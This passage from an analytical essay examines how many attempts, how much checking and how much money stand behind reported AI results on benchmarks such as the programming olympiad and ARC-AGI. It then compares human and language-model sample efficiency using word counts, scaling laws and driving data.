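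A language model can write a whole page from a twenty-word prompt. The prompt can be this short because most of what goes into the page comes from the model's weights, and because the user would be happy with any of an enormous number of pages. A user who would accept only one particular new page would have to put far more into the prompt, until writing the prompt was not much easier than writing the page.

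In *Infinity in computable probability*, McKubre-Jordens and Wilson (2020) observe that knowing some monkey must type Shakespeare's works does not help anyone find that monkey. Their experimenter, like the person checking the coin flips, can recognise the works only if they already have a copy.

A proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, tests whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. It does not contain the proof, so it can approve one that nobody has ever seen, and checking takes little compute. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean certificates. The objection to the weasel program, that its checker already contained the answer, does not apply to these results.

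Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but people still have to choose a problem worth solving and make sure that the statement expresses it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a formal check of every solution. One system solved two of the problems. According to the paper, the effect on mathematics will depend on experts understanding the solutions and the ideas in them, and this work has only begun.

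When a proof is in ordinary prose, experts have to check it themselves. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open, and human experts then evaluated what it found. They classified 13 problems as addressed. The system seemed to have found new solutions to five, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature. A formal check could have shown that all 13 proofs were valid, but not which were new.

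No program can check a poem or an essay the way Lean checks a proof. In post-training, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second model to predict those preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts these subjective labels with automatic signals such as software tests and valid proofs. The second model can score millions of answers without further human help, but its scores are based on the judgments of the people who compared the pairs.

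Readers may do more checking after the model has written something. If an editor reads a thousand generated poems at a minute each and prints the best one, the nearly 17 hours of reading count as part of the effort spent searching.

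## How many attempts and how much money stand behind reported results

If an editor prints the best of a thousand generated poems without mentioning the other 999, readers can't tell the program from one that writes a good poem every time. To judge the program, they need to know how often it succeeds and how much each attempt and each check costs. For some well-known AI results, enough of these numbers are public to estimate the cost of a success.

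### What one success costs

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. As with the coin, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt costs c to make and v to check, the average cost of a success is

(c + v)/p

because a success takes 1/p attempts on average.

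A program that solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time might cost $5 an attempt, plus $50 for an expert to check each answer. A hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and the average cost per success would be $55/0.01, or $5,500. If the developer publishes only a correct answer and says the program wrote it for $5, the statement is true but understates the average cost of a success by a factor of 1,100.

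Checking accounts for $5,000 of the $5,500 cost of a success. Cutting the price of an attempt from $5 to 5 cents would therefore only reduce that cost to $5,005. A free automatic checker would reduce it to $500. Raising the success rate to 50% would reduce it to $110, even with the expert's fee.

The expert can also make mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 attempts are right, and that the expert approves all of those but also one in every hundred wrong answers. Then 99 of the 9,900 wrong answers pass, and about half the approved answers are wrong. The expert has to be more accurate when right answers are rarer to keep that share from growing.

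The formula also assumes that the average success rate applies to every problem, which is seldom true. A program that averages 1% might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the other 99, so repeated attempts would add nothing. Real systems fall between these extremes. When OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, the model got 74% of the questions right with one answer to each. If every question had been equally hard and a perfect checker had picked the answers, three attempts would have raised the score to 98%. OpenAI generated 1,000 answers to each question, had a trained scoring program choose among them, and got 93%.

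Failures can go unreported without anyone being dishonest. If 500 people each try the 1% program once, on a problem of their own, about five will succeed. Those five are likely to post about it and the other 495 are not, so anyone following the subject sees five solved problems at $5 each.

### The programming olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school pupils. Contestants are given six problems, each worth 100 points, over two days, with five hours each day. Each problem is divided into subtasks. A contestant can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best score on each subtask counts.

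*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 contest under the same limits on time and submissions as the contestants. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each problem, though another passage of the paper says 10,000 for each subtask, which would be several times as many. It then generated its own test inputs, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. A gold medal required about 360.

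When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, so that the official graders checked every candidate, the score rose to 362.14. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average, compared with 213 when the system chose which ones to submit. The pool contained programs good enough for a gold medal, but the system could not identify them, and the olympiad's rules make choosing what to submit part of the task. The critics who objected to the 10,000 submissions were right that 213 is the score to compare with people's, but OpenAI had reported both scores in its announcement of o1.

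The objection soon went out of date. A version of OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions per problem. The contest took place after the model's training data ended. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem, at most about a tenth of o1's pool, and simply submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. o3 did much of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs.

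In 2025 an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants under the same time and submission limits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*. OpenAI used an ensemble of general-purpose models, none of them trained for the contest. We can't tell from the submission limit how many candidate answers the ensemble wrote and discarded.

Some contests penalize failed attempts. In the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a wrong submission adds 20 minutes to a team's time if the team later solves the problem, and total time breaks ties. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in 2025 and would have come first. An experimental model solved the hardest problem, which no human team solved, after nine submissions.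 If the ninth was the correct one, the eight failures added 160 minutes.

Developers of open models have published more about their pools of candidate programs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a score of 439.28 on the 2025 olympiad, less than a point above the gold threshold of 438.3, with at most 2,000 generated programs. With up to 5,000, the same model could reach 507.66. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, also measured single attempts. Their larger model, Ultra-CC, scored 304 on the 2025 problems with one program per problem and 502 with a five-round method. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ as much as possible, and uses their scores to guide the next round. The first round brought 344 points, and the four rounds of correction added 158.

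Ficek and colleagues then adapted Ultra-CC for the 2026 olympiad and ran it during the contest, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The organisers did not supervise the run, so the score is unofficial, but Ultra-CC had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

Even stronger evidence comes from a test that gives models fewer submissions than people get. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), updated at the end of October, covers three years of olympiad problems. Each model works without internet access and can run any tests it writes for itself, but it submits one final program per problem and never sees an official score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got full marks on all 18 problems, at $5.31 and $6.50 per problem. They took 24 and 32 minutes per problem on average, while the contest allows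 100. The 2026 problems came out after these models were trained, so their solutions cannot have been in the training data.

| Olympiad | System | Programs written per problem | Submissions per problem | Score (of 600) | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1, contest version | 10,000 | 50 | 213 | about 360 |
| 2024 | o1, contest version | 10,000 | 10,000 | 362.14 | about 360 |
| 2024 | o3 | 1,024 | 50 | 395.64 | about 360 |
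| 2025 | Ultra-CC | 1 | 1 | 304 | 438.3 |
| 2025 | Ultra-CC, five rounds | up to 1,000 | 50 | 502 | 438.3 |
| 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra | 1 final version | 1 | 600 | 361.12 |

Each program still takes a lot of work. Argon used 8.22 million tokens per problem, which at four characters a token is about six times the length of Shakespeare's complete works, though some of this was probably the same files read again. The claim that machines match people on olympiad problems still holds when this work is counted, because the price includes all of it, the average time was well within what contestants have, and contestants also try out and reject ideas before they submit anything.

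### The price of a puzzle

ARC has an unusually good public record of costs. Chollet built this test, which uses puzzles made of coloured grids, to measure how efficiently a system learns. The foundation that runs it, ARC Prize, now calls the original version ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on 100 puzzles at two budgets chosen by OpenAI.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the o3 preview solved 75.7% of puzzles with six samples per puzzle, at $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at $4,560 a puzzle. That is about $35 and $5,200 per solved puzzle. The larger run cost $453,000 more and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 for each additional one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The preview was therefore far from matching people on price, even though it was obviously not guessing.

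The dollar figures are partly conjecture. OpenAI never sold the preview, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains. ARC Prize therefore had to estimate the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by another model's price. It switched to o1-pro's price in March 2025 and to o3-pro's, $80 per million tokens, in December 2025. The ratio between the two runs, about 170 to 1, is much more reliable than either price.

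ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles, which take people about 300 seconds instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's public competition solved 24% of them at 20 cents a puzzle, or 83 cents per solved puzzle. That is much cheaper than a person, but the entry failed to solve the other 76%. It was also the best of 15,154 entries, so part of its lead over the others may have been luck. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 competition solved 91.25%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores up to 20 November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

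These high scores may depend on training with similar puzzles, the cost of which is not included in any price per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version, says developers can generate millions of such puzzles and train a model on them. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or explaining which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still matched the numbers to ARC's colours correctly.

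### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each has several levels, and the player gets no instructions and has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The score depends on how many actions the player takes, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. For each completed level it is

(h/a)^2

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number taken by a good but not exceptional performer among the people who completed the level. If the person needed 10 actions and the system needed 20, the system gets 25%. If it needed 100, it gets 1%. ARC Prize limits the extra credit for beating the person, gives more weight to later levels, and stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as people typically need.

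Under this scoring, trial and error lowers a system's score only if the trials take place in the game. Reasoning, calls to other software and discarded plans do not count as actions. The score therefore reflects how much experience a system needs with a new game, which is close to the "experience" in Chollet's definition of intelligence, but not how much computation it uses. ARC Prize also tested its levels with random play and aimed to accept only those that random play would beat less than once in 10,000 tries, though a few introductory levels are easier.

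When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. By late November, ARC Prize had recorded 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2.

ARC Prize admits in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected the number of actions to keep separating machines from people, even on games that both could complete. Astra's critics designed this measure of efficiency to expose brute force, but Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

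Astra achieved this with only one of two harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, and Astra scored 62.7% with it. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations, and with it Astra scored 99.9%. The second harness does not seem unfair, since people remember their earlier thoughts without any special software, but the scores reflect the software as well as the model. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts that providers may use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

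The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or $342 a game if that covers all 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they completed. People also fail, so the formula for the cost of a success applies to them too. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for inclusion if at least two of them completed it. When two in ten succeed, a completed game costs $12.78/0.2 + $5, or about $69, and when six in ten succeed it costs about $26. As of September 2026, Astra needed fewer actions than people on this test but cost about 5 to 13 times as much, so the claim of parity holds for actions but not for cost.

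Under the same testing rule, the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people in ten could solve each one. A single person who tried all 55 games would probably have left some unfinished.

ARC Prize also offers a comparison with the energy a brain uses, which seems less helpful. It estimates that the same amount of energy, bought as electricity, would cost 0.067 cents for one game, and suggests that this is closer to what a model's cost measures. But the $342 is a retail price that covers chips and staff as well as electricity, and may include a profit, so it makes more sense to compare it with a person's fee.

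There are cheaper perfect scores on the 25 public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a purpose-built system called Tycho that scored 100% on them for $2,986, or about $119 a game. But anyone can study the public games beforehand, so ARC Prize does not accept scores on them as a measure of progress. To show why, it released a program that also gets 100% by replaying moves that people had made, much as a printer can print a copy of *Hamlet* stored in its memory.

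### Equal budgets

ARC-AGI-3 compares people and machines by their actions, while *RE-Bench* (2024) compared them by time. *RE-Bench* came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and set seven machine-learning research tasks. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours in total for each task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, which either side could divide among several attempts, counting only the best, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

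The agents did far better than the experts when both had two hours, but the experts did far better when both had 32, so a reader who saw only one of these results would have been misled about the other. The agents could produce and test ideas more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they gained less from extra time. The two groups performed equally at some budget between two and eight hours, so the claim that agents matched experts would be neither true nor false without a stated time budget.

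Later benchmarks have often compared agents with one another. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six research agents, all running on the same language model, 100 experiments each to improve the starting program on each of 18 machine-learning tasks. The simplest agent, which keeps a change only if the result gets better, did almost exactly as well as one that runs an elaborate search through a tree of alternatives. The benchmark limited the number of experiments but not the deliberation between them, so one agent could cost much more to run than another. Zou and colleagues found no significant association between an agent's final improvement and the number of tokens or hours it used.

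More recent models can be both cheap and reliable. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations from research in theoretical physics. It got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Since these results cover all 50 problems, the cost of the failure is included, and each correct answer cost at most $3.06 before checking. If an expert charged $50 to check each answer, the cost per correct answer would be about $54. A world expert would take up to a day to solve a typical problem, which would likely cost several times as much.

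Checking the answers was harder than you would guess from that sum, because the answer key was unreliable. Several of Astra's answers were first marked wrong but turned out to be right, and the errors were in the human solutions. Astra clearly still matches people here after counting the attempts and money, but only on calculations that someone has already defined well enough to have one right answer.

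An attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, is among the expensive results. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a method that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, reduces the work of an attack from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to use, or nearly $1,700 an hour.

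No person works at that rate for long, but two years of expert review is expensive too, and it had not found the weakness. Whether the model was good value depends on how often such an effort succeeds. If it found a serious weakness in one scheme out of ten, at the same cost each time, a success would cost $1 million, ten times the published figure. That might still be a bargain for a government about to adopt a standard.

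### Open problems and silent failures

Success rates are hardest to establish for open problems in mathematics, because failed attempts aren't news. The Lean certificates for the ten solutions that OpenAI released in August 2026 show that the proofs are valid, but not how many problems the company tried. Ten successes out of 20 would be a very different result from ten out of 2,000, even though the proofs would be equally good.

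Researchers can measure a success rate only if they fix a list of problems in advance and report on all of them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, one system solved two of the 68 problems, or about 3%. In *From Solvers to Research*, the system seemed to find new solutions to five of 700 problems, or 0.7%. Low rates like these make checking expensive. If experts had checked one answer to each of the 700 problems at $50 per answer, the checking would have cost $7,000 for each new solution. Formal proofs avoid most of that expense.

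These rates apply to particular systems and may go out of date as quickly as the first ARC-AGI-3 scores did. They are also hard to compare with human success rates, because mathematicians seldom publish their failures and nobody knows how many have spent a month on an Erdős problem and given up. We cannot yet say whether a 3% success rate is better or worse than that of mathematicians, but reports of individual solutions make the rate look higher than it is.

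The mathematician Terence Tao described the effect of unreported failures in posts on Mastodon in July 2025, when AI companies were announcing gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Tao imagined a team leader who gives the six students days instead of hours, rewrites the questions into a more convenient form, lets the students work together, and submits only the best of their solutions. If none is good enough, the leader withdraws the team and nobody learns that it took part. Tao thought students who would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold this way.

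If each of six students independently solves a given problem 30% of the time, a leader who can recognise a correct solution will have one to hand in 88% of the time. If ten such teams enter and those that fail withdraw, the published success rate is 100%. Tao declined to comment on any company's self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest.

### What the bills leave out

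ARC Prize made efficiency a required part of every reported result because the o3 preview cost so much. The rule is sensible, but it covers only the run that produces the score, and developers usually make many other runs first. Ficek and colleagues disclose that they used the 2025 olympiad to choose the training and settings for their 2026 system. A developer who tries 50 configurations on an old test and publishes the best one has also carried out a search, and the price per problem leaves out the cost of that search. A configuration that scored best by luck should do worse on fresh problems, so the 2026 result is more convincing than the 2025 ones.

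Most of the dollar figures are the prices customers pay, not what developers spend. A company can sell access to a model below cost to attract customers, or well above cost if it has no competition. For a model that is not on sale, such as the o3 preview, outsiders cannot even look up a price.

These figures also leave out human labour. The $100,000 for the attack on HAWK covered only the use of the model, not the researcher's time or the work of anyone who suggested the target or confirmed the result. None of the figures includes a share of the training cost, which may be a fraction of a cent for a popular model and much more for one that few people use.

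All these omissions except the profit margin make machines look cheaper than they are. The human figure also leaves out costs. The $5 that ARC Prize paid for a puzzle covered about half a minute of a person's attention, but none of the years that person had spent learning to recognise patterns.

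## What human ability cost to produce

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in India in February 2026 that if a model's training counts against it, a person's upbringing has to count too. An interviewer had asked him about the electricity that AI uses. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his reply: "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." Altman counted 20 years of life and the food a person eats in that time, then added the 100 billion people who have ever lived, whose discoveries we inherit.

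The argument is reasonable, though some of the audience laughed at it. The result depends on whether we compare words, sensations, hours of practice or energy, and on when we start counting.

### Two hundred million words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference.

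Patel's estimate of 200 million words for a human is high. At 2,000 words an hour, that many words would take 100,000 hours, or about 15 hours a day for 18 years. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) puts young children's input at 100,000 to a million words a month. At that rate, the total over 18 years would be 22 million to 216 million words, so Patel's estimate is near the top of the range.

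The ratio depends more on the model. If we treat a word as one token, as Patel does, it comes out as follows.

| Training tokens | Ratio to 200 million words |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 15 trillion (Meta's Llama 3.1) | 75,000 |
| 36 trillion (Alibaba's Qwen 3) | 180,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

So the difference reaches a million-fold only at the top of Patel's range. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of small models trained on the speech that individual children heard, says children get 10 to 100 million words in early development, while large models often get 1 to 10 trillion. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 10,000 to a million. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats all such comparisons as rough illustrations, partly because web pages are so unlike the speech children hear.

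These ratios also compare total input for two learners that end up with different skills, so they don't directly measure sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A large model can discuss tax law in Portuguese and organic chemistry in Korean, which very few 18-year-olds can do, and some of its extra reading went toward that breadth.

A fairer test trains the model on about as many words as a child gets. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) compares models trained on 100 million words or fewer. On BLiMP, a test that pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, the best model preferred the grammatical sentence 81% of the time after training on 10 million words, and its top score was 86%. People's pooled judgments score 96%. None of the models consistently reached the human level on any of the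 grammar tests, but they got most of the way to it with about as many words as a child gets. The gap in grammar is therefore much smaller than a ratio of 50,000 suggests.

Children also seem to get better at learning as they go. Frank used checklists of words that the parents of 1,841 children, aged 8 to 36 months, had filled in at least three times. In Frank's statistical model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to

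age^κ

If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. The fitted values of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3, and at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ stayed near 1. Maturation may explain part of the difference, since a child's memory and processing speed improve with age. The evidence also comes from fitting a model to parents' reports, so it cannot show what causes the acceleration. But it suggests that the earlier of a child's 200 million words help the child learn more from the later ones, an effect these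 models did not reproduce.

### Evolution as earlier training

Many people object that evolution had already trained the child. Billions of years of selection shaped a newborn's brain, whereas a network's weights start as random numbers.

Patel replies that the genome is too small for evolution to have passed on anything like a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters, and only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits, so the whole genome can hold at most about 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a byte per letter.) By Patel's rough estimate, the largest models have 5 trillion weights. At one byte each, that is 5 terabytes, nearly 7,000 times the size of the genome. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good goals for the learner to pursue, and thinks the brain forms most of its connections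 during life.

This refutes the literal version of the objection, but a short piece of advice can save a learner years, and a short stretch of DNA might do the same. In a 2026 experiment, Lee and colleagues first trained a language model on about 160 million tokens of shifting grid patterns, which a short program can generate from simple random rules. The patterns contained no language, but the model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this initial training. It also did better than a model first trained on ten times as much ordinary text.

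So a compact head start can replace some data. A factor of 1.6 is far smaller than 50,000, but evolution had much longer to search for useful head starts than Lee and colleagues did. Nobody has measured how many fewer words people need because of the head starts they evolved.

### What the senses add

Patel estimates that people take in tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, counting what they see, hear and touch. If the figure is 100 billion, the model has trained on only 100 to 1,000 times as much data as a person.

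Measured in raw bits, the person has received about ten times as much data as a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and about a hundred times as much as one trained on 10 trillion. Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig eyes in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over Patel's 100,000 waking hours, one eye would send 3.6 × 10^15 bits, and we can ignore the other because it sees nearly the same things. At Kontoyiannis's entropy rate and four characters a token, 100 trillion tokens of text contain about 3.5 × 10^14 bits.

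*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on why brains and artificial networks learn so differently, calls the raw rate of sensory input meaningless because so much of the input is predictable. Someone who watches a computer screen for an hour receives 36 billion bits from each eye, but nearly all of them describe a room that has not changed.

Patel and the essay also point to deaf and blind people. A person who has been blind from birth has missed most of those bits but may be just as good at mathematics or law as anyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This claim is less certain, since a child in a signing family may see as much language as other children hear.

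The replies show that the sheer volume of sensation is a poor explanation for human learning, but they leave open whether some contact with the physical world is important. Blind people still handle objects and walk around furniture, and a model trained only on text has done neither.

### How much a larger model would help

Larger models learn more from each token, so people may need less data simply because their brains are larger networks. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each is equivalent to one weight, the brain is 20 times the size of Patel's 5-trillion-weight model.

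Patel's reply relies on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It is usually called the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they trained. It predicts a model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to more than 400 training runs and got 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

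Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D, where N is the model's size and D is the amount of training data, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. We can calculate how much data an infinitely large model would save as follows.

1. At the best choice of N and D, a 1% increase in N and a 1% cut in D leave the loss unchanged. This means that α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
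2. The size term is therefore 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. Together they come to 1.82 × B/D^β.
3. With infinitely many weights, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total loss.
4. The data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, so D can shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

The constants E, A and B drop out, so the result depends only on the exponents. Patel rounds it to ten, and a finite increase saves less.

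| Increase in weights | Reduction in data at equal loss |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times |
| 20 times | 4.5 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times |
| Infinite | 8.5 times |

Even infinite size would only reduce a ratio of 50,000 to about 6,000. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

The exact exponents hardly affect this result. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. A separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with both exponents at 0.353, also gives 7.1.

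The starting point affects it much more. The derivation assumes that the developer has chosen the best balance between model size and data, about 20 tokens per weight. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers now train on as many as 2,000 tokens per weight, because a small model is cheaper to run. If a model has 7.5 billion weights and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues imply that an infinitely large model would reach the same loss with about 86 billion tokens, or 175 times less data. (The original constants give a factor of about 60.) Much of the data that critics hold against such a model was used to make it cheaper to run. Still, 86 billion tokens is 430 times what a person hears and reads.

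An infinite model is also as far as possible from the models used to fit the formula, the largest of which had about 16 billion weights. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the formula's recommended balance between model size and data to be robust. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicted loss less accurately the further the tested models were from those used to fit it. The factor of 8.5 therefore comes from the formula, and nobody has measured it.

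The formula also describes training in which the model sees most of its text only once. Kim and colleagues asked what a developer could do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens, which happens to be Patel's figure for a childhood. Repeating the text too often made the models worse, because they memorised it. Much stronger weight decay, a method that keeps the weights small, prevented this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Kim and colleagues estimate that their best combination needs 5.17 times less data than the standard method. In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), the group Q Labs reports that after only a few weeks' work it used 100 million tokens to match a result that normally takes a billion.

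These gains come partly from using more weights, so they overlap with the 8.5-fold reduction. Even if we multiplied that reduction by a tenfold gain, the ratio would only fall from 50,000 to nearly 600. Patel is right that making current models larger cannot close the gap. Better training methods might close it, and most developers have had little reason to look for them while there was still plenty of unused text.

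### Twenty hours of driving

Patel's other main example is that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, those distances would take about 6.7 million and 330 million hours.

But the teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move, how people behave and what a stop sign is for. At 15 waking hours a day, that is about 88,000 hours.

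| What counts as the teenager's training | Ratio for Waymo | Ratio for Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of practice | 330,000 | 17 million |
| 16 years awake | 76 | 3,800 |

Patel anticipates this and says a gap of three to four orders of magnitude remains. That fits Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's, although Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles. Neither company necessarily trains on every mile its cars drive. Part of the gap also reflects the small size of the cars' models, as it does with small language models. The computer in a recent Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights if each takes half a byte. The brain has some 3,000 times as many connections.

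The two rows of the table show total and marginal sample efficiency. Total sample efficiency counts all the data a learner has needed to reach a skill, starting from nothing. Marginal sample efficiency counts only the additional data needed for the next skill, given what the learner already knows. The teenager's 20 hours are a marginal figure, while most figures people quote for machines are totals.

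Prior knowledge greatly shortens the time people need to learn a new task. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple platform game to remove familiar cues. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, hid the ladders among distracting textures and made things with the same function look different. When the main cues for objects were masked together, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. Many explored almost at random and resorted to memorising moves. In a smaller version of the game, most of the changes had little effect on a program that learned by trial and error, because it had never used those cues.

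Programs can also learn quickly when they get the same amount of play as people. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues described in 2024, beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of practice on each. It learned to predict what would happen in each game and then practised on its own predictions, which reduces playing time but requires more computation. It failed badly at games that require long exploration for rare rewards, such as *Private Eye*, where it scored about 100 points against nearly 70,000 for a person.

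So a good part of the human advantage comes from what people already know when they start. But prior knowledge doesn't explain all of it. If today's methods could give a program the equivalent of 16 years of general experience and then teach it to drive in 20 hours, companies would presumably have done that instead of collecting so many miles of driving.

### Learning the next thing

A pretrained language model also has a great deal of prior knowledge, so we can consider its marginal efficiency too. That efficiency depends on how the model learns.

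One way a model can learn is from its prompt. Given one example of an unfamiliar notation, or the manual for new software, it can often use the notation or software correctly straight away. The new text affects the calculations that produce each later token, but the model's weights do not change. This kind of learning takes about as little data as a person would need, and sometimes less. In the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person.

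The other way is further training, which does change the weights, and Patel thinks models are still very inefficient at it. A student might do a textbook exercise once or twice, but reinforcement learning can use hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. Patel argues that evolution does not justify this inefficiency, since pretraining should already have made up for whatever evolution gave people, and an educated person does not need 100 professors to learn a new programming language.

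This is Patel's best reply to the objection about evolution, but the evidence for it is indirect, mostly job advertisements and the revenue of companies that sell expert examples. Those show how much data developers buy for each skill, and developers may buy more than the minimum because they want a model to be reliable for millions of customers. A proper test would be to teach a trained model and an educated adult the same new skill and count the examples each needed to reach the same standard.

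A person who learns a notation usually still knows it the next day, whereas a model that learned it from a prompt needs the same text again in the next conversation. Software can store notes and put them back into the prompt, as it did for Astra between moves. But if a job takes years to learn, the notes will eventually be too long for the prompt, and then it matters how efficiently the model can learn through changes to its weights.

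### Food and electricity

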